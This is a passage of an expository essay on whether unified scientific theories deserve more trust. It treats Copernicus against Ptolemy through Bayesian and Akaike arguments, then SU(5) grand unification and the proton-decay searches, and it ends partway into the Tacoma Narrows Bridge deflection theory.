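Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, quotes the historian of astronomy Kuhn's verdict that Copernicus's finished system and Ptolemy's were equally accurate and each used over thirty circles. Both could misplace Mars by several degrees (the full Moon is half a degree wide). The Copernican tables were sometimes more accurate. When Jupiter passed Saturn in 1563, Tycho Brahe found that the Ptolemaic tables had the date wrong by about a month and the Copernican tables by a few days. But astronomers could not count on such an improvement for every planet.

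Each planet drifts eastward against the stars at its own pace, and Mars takes 1.88 years to go all the way round. Every so often a planet stops and moves backwards for a while, in what astronomers call retrograde motion, before resuming its course. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn do this only around opposition, when they are opposite the Sun in the sky.

Ptolemy produced this motion with two circles for each planet. The planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle, the deferent, with the Earth near its middle. The planet seems to go backwards when its motion on the epicycle runs against the motion of the epicycle's centre and outpaces it. In Copernicus's system the Earth overtakes a slower outer planet, which then appears to slip back against the stars. The Earth takes one year to go round, so it overtakes a planet with a period of P years once every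 S years, where

1/S = 1 − 1/P

| | Period P (years) | Interval S between retrogressions (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.88 | 2.14 |
| Jupiter | 11.86 | 1.09 |
| Saturn | 29.46 | 1.04 |

The calculated intervals agree with the observed ones. Once Copernicus had a planet's period, he could not choose how often it reversed direction. The geometry of epicycles alone does not determine this. Ptolemy could have made Mars reverse several times in each interval, instead of once, by changing its speed on the epicycle.

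The speeds that Ptolemy needed follow a pattern. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. For Mercury and Venus, the centre of the epicycle stays in line with the Sun. (The "Sun" here is an average Sun that moves at a constant rate.) Ptolemy knew about this pattern and built it into his system, but he couldn't explain it. In the fifteenth century Georg Peurbach, who also put the Earth at the centre, remarked that every planet shares something of the Sun's motion. In Copernicus's system, the shared part is the motion of the Earth, from which astronomers observe all the planets.

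Tycho later proposed a system in which the planets go round the Sun and the Sun goes round a stationary Earth. It has the same relative motions as Copernicus's, so it explains the pattern equally well. Unification can therefore support putting the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but it cannot show that the Earth moves.

### Fewer adjustable numbers

Copernicus's pupil Rheticus defended the new system by comparing God to a clockmaker, who avoids superfluous wheels. This is an assumption about the world, like Maxwell's, and Rheticus supported it with little more than the authority of the ancient physician Galen. Kuhn concluded that the first astronomers to choose between the systems could rely only on taste. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, Forster and Sober (1994) gave a reason to prefer a more unified theory that depends on neither taste nor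 a view of nature. They drew it from a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973.

The theorem concerns overfitting, in which a formula fits the chance errors in the data, as the river formula with thirty adjustable numbers did. Suppose someone weighs an object ten times on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of one gram, and uses the mean to estimate its weight. The squared differences between the ten readings and their mean add up to 9 on average. If she weighs the object ten more times, the squared differences between the new readings and the old mean add up to 11 on average. The old mean fits the first ten readings too well because she calculated it from them.

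Statisticians usually measure fit by the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. For errors that follow the normal curve, it falls by half the sum of the squared differences (measured in standard deviations). The difference between 9 and 11 therefore makes the fit look one unit better than it will be on new readings. Akaike showed that, with enough data and under fairly general conditions, every adjustable parameter exaggerates the fit by about one unit. To estimate how well a model will predict, one subtracts the exaggeration:

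score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable parameters

A model with fewer parameters can then win although it fits worse:

| | Adjustable parameters | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | 10 | −100 | −110 |
| Unified model, small misfit | 3 | −104 | −107 |
| Unified model, larger misfit | 3 | −109 | −112 |

If the unified model has a log-likelihood of −104, it makes the data about 55 times less probable than the patchwork does but still has better expected accuracy. At −109, the patchwork has better expected accuracy. The break-even point is −107, because the unified model has seven fewer parameters, which offsets a log-likelihood seven units lower.

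A unified theory often has fewer parameters because it uses the same numbers for several phenomena. In the simplest version of Ptolemy's system, with plain circles and no link to the Sun, each of the five planets needs two periods and two starting positions, and the Sun needs one of each, for a total of 22 numbers. Copernicus needs one period and one starting position for each of six planets, or 12 numbers. Both systems need five more for the relative sizes of the circles. If they fit equally well, Copernicus therefore leads by ten units. But in Ptolemy's actual system, the Sun's motion sets one period and one starting position for each planet. This removes ten adjustable numbers, which eliminates Copernicus's lead.

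The allowance for having fewer parameters also matters less as data accumulate. In the example, seven useless parameters would improve the patchwork's fit by 3.5 units on average, just by fitting noise. The patchwork leads the first unified model by 4 units, so only about 0.5 of that lead reflects a real fault in the model. With ten times as much data, the real part grows to about 5 while the noise still contributes 3.5, so the patchwork would lead by about 8.5 units, more than the allowance of seven. Myrvold points out that on this account unification should also count for less when measurements become more precise. That fits the Copernican case badly, because the link between the planets and the Sun is just as striking to an astronomer with excellent instruments.

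Akaike's theorem concerns new data from the same conditions as the old. A score based on planetary positions from 1500 to 1550 estimates how well a model would predict other positions from those fifty years. It doesn't cover positions a century later, when a small error in a planet's period would have added up to a large error in its predicted position. Someone who has to rely on the model in other conditions therefore needs a further argument that it will predict well there.

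### When one phenomenon predicts another

Myrvold explains the value of unification differently. He says a theory unifies two phenomena when, if the theory is true, learning about one tells us more about the other than it would on background knowledge alone. He treats probabilities as degrees of reasonable belief, which people revise by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in.

Let e₁ and e₂ be statements describing two phenomena. On background knowledge alone, learning e₁ multiplies the probability of e₂ by

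D = Pr(e₂ | e₁) / Pr(e₂)

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the phenomena have nothing to do with each other, D is 1. For someone who also supposes that a theory h is true, the factor is

Dₕ = Pr(e₂ | e₁ and h) / Pr(e₂ | h)

Myrvold measures how far h unifies the two phenomena by U = log₂ Dₕ − log₂ D. U is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio Dₕ/D.

This quantity turns up in the calculation of how strongly the evidence supports the theory. By Bayes' theorem, learning both phenomena multiplies the probability of h by Pr(e₁ and e₂ | h) / Pr(e₁ and e₂). The top of this fraction equals Pr(e₁ | h) × Pr(e₂ | h) × Dₕ, and the bottom equals Pr(e₁) × Pr(e₂) × D. So the whole fraction is

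[Pr(e₁ | h) / Pr(e₁)] × [Pr(e₂ | h) / Pr(e₂)] × [Dₕ / D]

On a logarithmic scale, the support from the two phenomena together equals the support from e₁ alone plus the support from e₂ alone plus U. This holds for any assignment of probabilities, so nobody has to favour unified theories beforehand or add extra support for them afterwards.

Suppose that two phenomena are independent on background knowledge and each has a probability of 1/10. A theory also gives each of them a probability of 1/10, but makes the second certain if the first occurs. Neither phenomenon alone supports the theory. But the probability of both occurring is 1/10 if the theory is true and only 1/100 on background knowledge. Observing both therefore makes the theory ten times as probable as before, a gain of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A prior probability of 2 per cent, for instance, would rise to 20 per cent.

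For Mars, the two phenomena are its period of 1.88 years and the 2.14-year interval between its retrogressions. If the planets go round the Sun, each figure determines the other. On a bare theory of epicycles, without the link to the Sun, the period gives little or no information about the interval. If an astronomer who knew only that planets sometimes go backwards had a one in ten chance of guessing the interval for each of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the three links together would favour Copernicus over the bare theory by a factor of about 1,000.

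Ptolemy's actual system includes the link to the Sun, so it also makes each figure determine the other and receives the same increase in support as Copernicus's. Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, uses coins to explain how the two systems still differ. Someone sees two identical lists of ten coin tosses. The lists may come from one coin, from two coins, or from two coins whose results happened to agree. The agreement makes the one-coin hypothesis 1,024 times more probable relative to the plain two-coin hypothesis. The coincidence hypothesis gains by the same factor, but its extra claim made it 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis to begin with, so those two end up equally probable.

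Myrvold compares Ptolemy's system to the coincidence hypothesis. Before the observations, someone who believed in epicycles had no reason to expect that they would all keep step with the Sun. If the bare theory of epicycles and the Copernican theory started out equally probable, Ptolemy's more specific version must have started out far less probable than the Copernican theory, and must remain so after the observations. This argument depends on judging what it would have been reasonable to believe before measuring the planets' periods and the timing of their retrogressions, which astronomers had known for well over a thousand years. Myrvold thinks readers can make that judgment roughly.

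The starting probabilities also explain why Ptolemy could reasonably keep the Earth still. He thought that if the Earth turned eastward, it would outrun the clouds and anything thrown into the air, so nobody would ever see them move east. Anyone who accepted this physics had to give a moving Earth a very low probability, which a factor of 1,000 might not overcome. Tycho's system avoided the problem by keeping the Earth still, while centring the planets' orbits on the Sun.

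Myrvold's measure also avoids the difficulty that Friedman faced with laws joined by "and". If a "theory" states only that e₁ and e₂ both occur, anyone who accepts it is already certain of each, so learning one adds nothing about the other. Then Dₕ is 1, and the conjunction of two independent phenomena does not unify them. For the same reason, an almanac with every position filled in does not unify anything by this measure. The general theory, with its periods and distances still blank, does unify phenomena, because we can use one observation to fill a blank and then predict another.

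Newton's law of gravity gives a more quantitative case. Suppose that the Sun attracts all the planets with a single force that varies as some power λ of the distance. If a planet's nearest point to the Sun moves forward by p degrees in each revolution, Newton's mathematics gives, for a nearly circular orbit,

λ = 1 / (p/360 + 1)² − 3

Newton derived this relation in the *Principia*, and the Bertrand formula that Hall used for Mercury is equivalent to it. An orbit that does not turn has p = 0, so λ = −2, and the planets' periods must grow as the 1.5 power of their distances, as Kepler had found. If the orbits turned by one degree per revolution, λ would be about −2.0055 and Saturn's year would be about two months longer relative to the Earth's. So the slow turning of one orbit gives information about the periods of all the planets, which it need not do if each planet had its own force. More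 precise observations make this agreement more impressive, whereas they make protection against noise less useful.

The two arguments are compatible. In *When is the simpler theory better?*, the abstract of a lecture, Sober describes two settings in which simplicity can bear on what the world is like, one involving likelihoods and one involving model selection. Myrvold's argument is about likelihoods, and Akaike's theorem is about model selection.

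### Lupus, light quanta and the role of causes

The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold had measured the wrong thing. In Lange's view, a unified theory gains support by tracing several phenomena to a common origin, and it can do this even if none of them gives information about the others. Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, develops one of Lange's examples. A patient has pleuritis, an inflammation of the lining of the lungs, and a rash across the cheeks. The patient may have lupus, which causes both, or may have two separate diseases, flu causing the pleuritis and Bloom's syndrome causing the rash. Lupus seems the better diagnosis because it explains both symptoms. But if the patient has lupus, learning about the rash may not make pleuritis any more probable than lupus already makes it. In that case, neither diagnosis unifies the symptoms by Myrvold's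 measure.

Myrvold answers that if the two diagnoses make the symptoms equally probable, the choice depends on how common the diseases are. If each of the three diseases affects one person in a thousand and they occur independently, lupus is 1,000 times as common as the combination of the other two, and the doctor should favour it. But if lupus affected one person in a million and each of the others one in a hundred, the combination would be 100 times as common as lupus. A doctor who still diagnosed lupus because it was a single explanation would usually be wrong.

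Blanchard accepts this arithmetic but thinks explanation still matters. In the lupus diagnosis, the same disease explains the pleuritis and the rash, so if one explanation is true, the other must be too, whereas flu gives no reason to expect Bloom's syndrome. When explanations support one another in this way, their combination is more probable before anyone considers the symptoms. In the example with three equally common diseases, the advantage is the same factor of 1,000. Blanchard therefore thinks unity can raise a theory's starting probability, other things being equal. This seems to be why such diagnoses often succeed, although the doctor still needs to know how common the diseases are.

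Lange also considered Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light consists of separate quanta of energy. One could say instead that light has no quanta but, by coincidence, always behaves as though it did. Both hypotheses connect the same phenomena, so they unify them equally by Myrvold's measure, yet Lange argued that Einstein took the phenomena to significantly support only the first. Myrvold replies that Lange has confused how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability with how probable the hypothesis is afterward. The evidence raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, but the one with the coincidence was less probable to begin with, so it remains less probable. Myrvold treats the existence of atoms similarly. The physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen phenomena that, if atoms exist, all provide measurements of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance.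 Someone who denied atoms could add that the thirteen results just happen to agree, but would have to accept that this addition is improbable.

Clark Glymour raised a more general objection in 2015, arguing that probabilistic measures of this type do not capture what scientists regard as good explanations and are little use for selecting hypotheses. Myrvold agrees with the first point. He now distinguishes mutual information unification, in which phenomena provide information about each other, from common origin unification, in which they share a cause or some other explanation. Either can occur without the other. He claims only that when people revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, mutual information adds to the evidence's support for a theory, while a common origin adds nothing beyond the mutual information it creates.

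The second part of Glymour's complaint is harder to dismiss, because people rarely know the probabilities that the calculation requires. The philosopher Peter Lipton suggested that people look for good explanations partly because this is easier than estimating probabilities and often gives a similar answer. Myrvold accepts this as a rule of thumb, but argues that anyone who needs an accurate appraisal should use the probabilities to correct it when the two disagree. Decisions that put lives at risk presumably need that accuracy.

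### The surprise of finding a unified theory

More recently, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid have argued in *Unification and Surprise* that Myrvold takes too narrow a view of the evidence. Scientists often face data from such different fields that they do not expect any single theory to cover them all. If someone then finds one, that discovery is itself evidence. A likely reason the data allow a unified theory is that the correct theory is unified. If a serious search also finds no other unified theories, the one already found is more likely to be correct.

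Their numerical example begins with a probability of 2/11, or 0.18, that the correct theory is unified. If the correct theory is not unified, there may still be a false unified theory that fits the existing data. When scientists are sure that a unified theory fitting the data exists, finding one teaches them nothing, and its probability of being correct stays at 0.18. When they think there is only one chance in ten that such a theory would exist if the correct theory were not unified, the calculation is

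0.182 / (0.182 + 0.818 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

A small deduction for the chance that a second unified theory exists reduces this to 0.66.

This gives a sensible result for conspiracy theories, which trace many events to a common origin. A skilled inventor can construct such a story for almost any set of events, so the existence of one is unsurprising and is not evidence that it is true. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the figure of one in ten. If the chance were one in two, the same method would give about 0.25 instead of 0.66. Castellani and her colleagues recognise that surprise is not evidence when it comes from ignorance of what theorists could construct. Scientists have to estimate how many theories nobody has thought of, and for a new kind of theory they may have little basis for that estimate.

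### How large a misfit unification can outweigh

Blanchard rewrites Myrvold's result to compare two theories. The odds between them after the evidence depend on their prior odds, on how probable each theory makes each phenomenon on its own, and on how much each theory unifies the phenomena. Measured in bits, these quantities add up, so greater unification can compensate for a worse fit.

Suppose a unified theory and a patchwork start out equally probable, and the unified theory gains 3.32 bits by linking two phenomena that the patchwork treats as independent. If the unified theory makes a third, unrelated measurement only a fifth as probable as the patchwork does, it loses 2.32 bits and stays ahead by one bit, or odds of two to one. If it makes that measurement only a twentieth as probable, it loses 4.32 bits and falls behind by one bit.

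If errors follow the normal curve, a theory that misses a measurement by z standard errors loses about 0.72 × z² bits to a rival that predicts it exactly. The 3.32 bits from the link therefore offset a single miss of about 2.1 standard errors, or ten misses of about 0.7 standard errors each.

If new instruments are ten times as precise and the discrepancy is still there, it amounts to 21 standard errors and provides 332 bits of evidence against the unified theory. The link between the two phenomena, if it survives, also becomes stronger evidence for the theory, because a chance agreement at the finer precision is about ten times less probable, but this adds only another 3.32 bits. A unified theory with a real fault can therefore stay ahead only if it connects a great many phenomena or someone finds a version without the fault.

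The Copernican tables could misplace Mars by several degrees. Sixteenth-century observers could measure a planet's position to a small fraction of a degree, so this error was far too large for any bonus for unification to offset. Ptolemy's tables were no better. The link to the Sun supported the general theory that the planets go round the Sun, but left the exact shapes of their orbits open. Kepler kept that arrangement and replaced the circles with ellipses, and his tables of 1627 reduced the errors for Mars to a fraction of a degree. Before then, someone who needed to know where Mars would be on a given night had good evidence that the planets go round the Sun, but no good reason to trust the position the Copernican tables gave.

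## Grand unification and the proton decay that was not found

Copernicus's system explained facts about the planets that astronomers had known for centuries. The SU(5) theory, which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in *Unity of All Elementary-Particle Forces* (1974), also explained long-known facts, but it made a new prediction that experimenters could check within a decade, which was that protons eventually decay. SU(5) is the simplest grand unified theory, meaning one that treats the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as a single force. The Standard Model, which treats the forces separately, implies that for all practical purposes protons never decay. So far, experiments have agreed with the Standard Model.

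### What SU(5) joined together

Ordinary matter consists of quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, and leptons, such as the electron and the neutrino. The strong force binds quarks together, the electromagnetic force acts between electric charges, and the weak force can change one kind of particle into another. In the Standard Model, each force has its own group of symmetries, which are changes to the equations that leave every result the same. Physicists write the combination as SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), and they have to measure a strength for each of the three groups. SU(5) is one larger group that contains all three and has a single strength.

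The main attraction was that the theory explained why electric charges match. A hydrogen atom is neutral because the proton's charge exactly cancels the electron's, to about one part in 10²¹ according to experiments. But the proton is made of quarks and the electron is not, so it is not obvious why their charges should be related at all. Georgi and Glashow (1980), in *Unified theory of elementary-particle forces*, explained how SU(5) connects them. Its smallest family has five members: three varieties of down quark, the positron (the electron's antiparticle) and an antineutrino. The symmetry requires their charges to add up to zero. With a charge of 1 for the positron and 0 for the antineutrino,

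3 × (charge of the down quark) + 1 + 0 = 0

so the down quark has a charge of −1/3. An up quark has one unit more, or 2/3, because the weak force turns one into the other by exchanging a particle with one unit of charge. A proton contains two up quarks and a down quark, so its charge is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as the positron's.

Ordinary matter contains ten other kinds of particle, counting each variety and direction of spin separately. Five members form exactly ten pairs, and those pairs have the right charges for the ten particles. Georgi and Glashow stressed that this "did not have to work" and considered it the theory's first success. SU(5) unifies these facts by Myrvold's measure, because anyone who accepts it can work out the quarks' charges from the electron's. But its advantage over the Standard Model is smaller than it first appears, because the Standard Model's equations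 are inconsistent unless the charges in each family satisfy certain sums, and those sums nearly determine the charges without any larger group.

SU(5) also linked the strengths of the forces. These strengths change with distance, and the strong force becomes weaker as particles get closer. Georgi, Helen Quinn and Steven Weinberg calculated in 1974 that the three strengths should become equal at about 10⁻²⁹ centimetres. From this they predicted the weak mixing angle, which describes how the electromagnetic and weak forces combine. The square of its sine should be about 0.20, but the best measurement at the time was 0.35. Georgi and Glashow say this did not trouble them because they were not yet sure of the separate theories they had joined. By 1980 the measured value had fallen to 0.23 ± 0.02.

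### Why protons should decay

Since SU(5) puts quarks and leptons in the same family, it needs particles that turn one into the other. It has twelve of these, which Georgi and Glashow call X particles. When an up quark and a down quark in a proton exchange an X, they become a positron and an antiquark. The antiquark joins the remaining up quark to form a neutral pion, so the proton has turned into a positron and a pion. This should almost never happen, because an X is about 10¹⁵ times as heavy as a proton and two quarks have to come within 10⁻²⁹ centimetres of each other to exchange one.

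The proton's lifetime τ grows with the fourth power of the mass M of the X particles. With standard values for the other quantities, *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026) gives

τ ≈ 10³⁵ years × (M / 10¹⁶ GeV)⁴

where a GeV is roughly the mass of a proton. A mass of 10¹⁵ GeV corresponds to a lifetime of 10³¹ years, the estimate that Georgi and Glashow gave in 1980. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, but a lifetime of 10³¹ years means that each proton has one chance in 10³¹ of decaying in any given year. A thousand tons of matter contain about 5 × 10³² protons and neutrons, so Georgi and Glashow expected about 50 of them to decay every year.

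### Watching a tank of water

Physicists from Irvine, Michigan and Brookhaven built the IMB detector in a salt mine near Cleveland. It held 8,000 tons of water, with light sensors on the walls. If a proton decayed into a positron and a pion, the positron would travel through the water faster than light does there and give off a cone of bluish light, which would reach the wall as a ring. The pion would break up at once into two gamma rays, which would make rings on the opposite side. The particles' energies should add up to the mass of a proton, and their momenta should nearly cancel. The rock above the mine blocked most cosmic rays but not the neutrinos they produce in the atmosphere, and these neutrinos sometimes cause similar flashes.

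In 1983 the IMB team reported that it had found no proton decays into a positron and a pion in 80 days of data from 3,300 tons of water. If protons lived for 10³¹ years and always decayed this way, about 24 decays should have occurred. The team concluded that the lifetime for this decay was at least 6.5 × 10³¹ years. By then theorists had lowered the lifetime predicted by the minimal theory, the version with only the particles it strictly needs, to about 4.5 × 10²⁹ years. They allowed for an error of a factor of fifty in either direction, but even the upper end of that range was below the IMB limit. Kamiokande, a smaller detector in a Japanese mine, had better light sensors and by 1989 had raised the limit to 2.6 × 10³² years.

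Its successor, Super-Kamiokande, began taking data in 1996. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (Takenaka, Abe and colleagues, 2020) describes a tank of 50,000 tons of very pure water about 1,000 metres under a mountain, with more than 11,000 light sensors facing inward. A computer program finds the rings of light and sorts them by their edges, which are fuzzy for positrons and gamma rays and crisp for heavier particles such as muons. It also looks for the faint gamma ray that hydrogen emits when it captures a neutron, because neutrinos often knock neutrons loose in the water.

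Takenaka and colleagues found no candidates for the positron-and-pion decay in data equivalent to watching 450,000 tons of water for a year. That amounts to 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years, and the detector would recognise somewhat more than a third of such decays. When one expects 2.3 events, the chance of seeing none is 10 per cent, so the shortest lifetime compatible with the result at 90 per cent confidence is about

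1.5 × 10³⁵ × 0.37 / 2.3 ≈ 2.4 × 10³⁴ years

| Year | Detector | Minimum lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | IMB | 6.5 × 10³¹ |
| 1989 | Kamiokande | 2.6 × 10³² |
| 1998 | Super-Kamiokande | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 2020 | Super-Kamiokande | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

The 1998 figure comes from *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0* (Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, 1998), which used about a seventeenth as much data. If protons had the lifetime that Georgi and Glashow expected in 1980, some 15,000 would have decayed during the observations that Takenaka and colleagues analysed.

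### What physicists gave up and what they kept

Physicists gave up the minimal SU(5) theory during the 1980s. In 1991 precise measurements at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave them a second reason to reject it by showing that the three strengths do not quite meet at one point if no new particles exist with masses between those of the known particles and the X particles. The measured mixing angle, which had seemed to be moving towards the prediction, had settled near 0.231. That was close enough to the prediction to be encouraging when the uncertainty was 0.02, but not once measurements became many times more precise.

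The wider research programme survived because other unified theories predict different lifetimes. Supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model, gives each known particle a heavier partner. These partners would change how the strengths of the forces vary with distance, so that the strengths meet at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV. By the formula above, decay through the X particles would then give the proton a lifetime of about 1.6 × 10³⁶ years, far longer than any experiment has been able to test. Supersymmetric theories also predict another decay, into an antineutrino and a kaon. *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026) gives the current minimum lifetime for that decay as 5.9 × 10³³ years. Hitoshi Murayama and Aaron Pierce argued in 2002 that the limit at that time already excluded the simplest supersymmetric version of SU(5), though other theorists replied that different assumptions about the partners'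 masses could save it. The Large Hadron Collider has found no supersymmetric partners so far.

The search continues. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) cover other ways a proton might decay, and neither reports more events than atmospheric neutrinos would produce. Workers finished excavating the cavern for Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan's next large detector, in the summer of 2025, and it should take its first data in 2028, according to Kralik's *Status of the Hyper-Kamiokande experiment* (2026). After ten years it should be sensitive to lifetimes of up to 10³⁵ years for the positron-and-pion decay, according to *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects on proton decay searches* (2026).

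If Hyper-Kamiokande also finds no proton decay, theorists will not have to change much. The present limit on the proton's lifetime implies that the X particles have a mass of at least 0.70 × 10¹⁶ GeV, and a limit of 10³⁵ years would raise this only to 1.0 × 10¹⁶ GeV. Detecting decay would be strong evidence for grand unification, but not detecting it would exclude only the theories with lighter X particles. The minimal theory was easier to refute, because measurements of the three strengths determined the mass of its X particles and therefore the proton's lifetime.

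### A unification that passed its tests

A less ambitious unification was succeeding at the same time. In the 1960s Glashow, Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed the electroweak theory, which combines the electromagnetic and weak forces. It predicted a new kind of weak interaction, the neutral current, in which a neutrino can strike another particle without either changing its identity. Salam (1979), in his Nobel lecture, dated the first experimental confirmation to some six years earlier. The theory also required three heavy particles, the W⁺, the W⁻ and the Z. In its simplest form, their masses satisfy

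M(W) / M(Z) = cos θ

where θ is the weak mixing angle. With the value of θ measured in 1980, the theory gave masses of about 78 GeV for the W and 89 GeV for the Z, and smaller quantum effects added a few GeV to each. Experimenters at CERN found both in 1983, the year in which IMB reported no decays, and later measurements put the masses at 80.4 and 91.2 GeV.

Glashow helped to create both the electroweak theory and SU(5), which relied on the same mathematics. SU(5) was more unified, since it has one interaction strength where the electroweak theory has two, but it went much further beyond the evidence. Experimenters had already studied the weak force down to about 10⁻¹⁶ centimetres, and the masses of the W and Z particles followed from their measurements at that scale. The proton's lifetime depended on what happens at 10⁻²⁹ centimetres. To calculate it, theorists had to assume that no unknown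 particle changed the interaction strengths across the thirteen powers of ten in between.

### What a fair record would count

Physicists often cite Newton's account of the heavens and the earth, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light, and the electroweak theory as evidence that unified theories tend to be right, but a fair record must also include the failures. Lord Kelvin proposed in 1867 that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years trying to unify gravity with electromagnetism, and Werner Heisenberg announced an equation for all matter in 1958 that failed.

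People tend to forget theories like these, and nobody can count the ones whose authors found the fault before publishing. If physicists had proposed fifty serious unified theories and five had succeeded, the success rate would be 10 per cent. A textbook that described all five successes but only five of the failures would make the rate look like 50 per cent.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. In his Nobel lecture, *Towards a unified theory*, Glashow (1980) called Hideki Yukawa's early attempt to unify the strong and weak forces "fully forty years premature". Yukawa published it in 1935, so Glashow was presumably counting forward to grand unified theories like his own. In 1983 the IMB result counted against the simplest of them. A historian who calls a failed theory premature in effect counts it as a success, and may later have to count it as a failure again. The historian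 also has to decide whether SU(5) and its many successors are one attempt or dozens.

To show that unity makes a theory more reliable, one would have to compare unified theories with disunified ones that fitted the evidence equally well at the time, counting only predictions made before they were tested. Even a complete list of unified theories would not be enough without that comparison. By this standard, the proton's lifetime counts as one success for the disunified theories.

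### What unity shows

The philosopher Margaret Morrison questioned whether even the electroweak theory supports the idea that nature is unified. In *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000), she argued that unifying phenomena is different from explaining them. Physicists often unify phenomena by finding a mathematical structure that fits them all, but that structure need not identify a common cause. The electroweak theory has two symmetry groups with separate strengths, and physicists have to measure the angle at which the two mix. On her account, the theory combines two forces without showing that they are really one. Georgi and Glashow made a similar point when they called it a "partial unification". The theory's success is still impressive, because its structure linked the mixing angle to the masses of the W and Z before anyone had seen either particle. That supports the theory whether or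 not the link counts as an explanation.

Tim Maudlin treats unification as a matter of degree in *On the Unification of Physics* (1996). Two forces are weakly unified if they only obey the same laws of motion. Electricity and magnetism are more strongly unified because a change in one produces the other. The strongest unity appears in relativity, where they are a single field that observers moving at different speeds divide differently into electric and magnetic parts. The electroweak theory falls short of this because its two symmetry groups remain separate. A theory with a single group, such as SU(5), would come closer. The record is therefore harder to read in favour of unity, because SU(5) failed despite ranking higher on Maudlin's scale than the electroweak theory.

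Richard Dawid, who helped develop the argument about surprise, thinks physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before they can test it. His *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) describes three: a long search has turned up no alternatives, earlier theories from the same research tradition have succeeded, and the theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain. A supporter of SU(5) could have claimed at least the last two in 1980, because the electroweak theory had succeeded and the ten pairs had unexpectedly matched the remaining particles. The first would have been weak, because Georgi had found a rival based on a larger group, SO(10), on the same evening as SU(5). Dawid can fairly answer that these reasons only make a theory more probable and that the general idea of grand unification has not been refuted. But the second reason depends on how often earlier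 theories succeeded, so anyone who uses it needs a fair record of successes and failures, which physicists do not have.

In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that her colleagues have mistaken their sense of beauty for evidence and so have spent decades on theories, including supersymmetric ones, that experiments do not support. Her criticism is less convincing for SU(5), which made a definite prediction and lost most of its support when the prediction failed. It applies better to later grand unified theories, in which physicists can raise the mass of the X particles after each unsuccessful search.

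Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about which merits of a theory matter most and which bear on whether to believe it. All three groups ranked the merits very similarly, which suggests that choosing between theories is less arbitrary than some philosophers have claimed. Social scientists in particular thought that simplicity bears on a theory's truth, while philosophers did not. All three groups cared more about having few principles than about having few kinds of thing. SU(5) fits that preference because it replaces three symmetry groups with one, though it adds twelve new particles. But agreement about what to value in a theory is not evidence that theories with those merits make better predictions.

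### Pursuing, believing and relying on SU(5)

SU(5) was worth pursuing because it explained several facts at once and suggested an experiment that physicists could afford. The detectors were useful even though they detected no proton decay. In 1987 Kamiokande and IMB recorded neutrinos from an exploding star, and in 1998 Super-Kamiokande showed that neutrinos change from one type to another, which implies that they have mass. Nobody could have counted on these discoveries, but the search for proton decay would have been worthwhile without them, because either result would have taught physicists something important.

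The case for believing in grand unification is weaker. The matching charges are still some evidence that quarks and leptons belong together, much as the planets' link to the Sun was evidence for Copernicus's general arrangement. But nobody has yet found a grand unified theory whose new predictions have come true. Someone who shares Nicholas Maxwell's assumption that nature is unified may expect such a theory to exist, but they can't tell from that assumption which theory it is.

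This case counts against relying on the unified theory. SU(5) matched the known charges and came close to the measured mixing angle, but neither success tested the assumption about unknown particles on which its predicted proton lifetime depended. The Standard Model, which keeps the forces separate and takes many constants from measurement, better predicted what would happen in the detector. Anyone who relied on SU(5)'s estimate of 10³¹ years would have expected protons to decay into positrons and pions at least 2,400 times as often as they do.

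## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge: a general theory against builders' rules

In the 1930s, American engineers relied on a general theory to build suspension bridges longer and more slender than any before them. The theory let a designer calculate how a bridge of any size would bend under traffic and wind. Its rival was a set of rules about stiffness and proportion that builders had drawn from earlier bridges, including some that fell. Engineers disagreed over which to follow for a bridge across the Tacoma Narrows, a strait in Washington State, and those who trusted the theory prevailed. The bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November.

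### How the deflection theory works

In a suspension bridge, two main cables hang between towers, and vertical hangers connect them to the deck. Because a cable changes shape when a heavy load moves along it, builders put trusses (frameworks of steel bars) along the edges of the deck to stiffen it. Engineers used the elastic theory, which Griggs (2022), in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, traces to William Rankine, to decide how strong the trusses had to be. That theory treats the cable as though it kept its original shape under traffic. At each point the truss must then resist a bending moment, a force multiplied by a distance, of

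M = M₀ − h·y

where M₀ is the moment the traffic would cause if there were no cable, h is the extra pull that the traffic puts on the cables, and y is the cables' sag at that point.

The Austrian engineer Josef Melan allowed for the cables' movement. Where the deck sinks by a distance v, the cables sink with it, and their whole pull H acts through a deeper sag. Most of H comes from the weight of the bridge itself. The extra sag relieves the truss:

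M = M₀ − h·y − H·v

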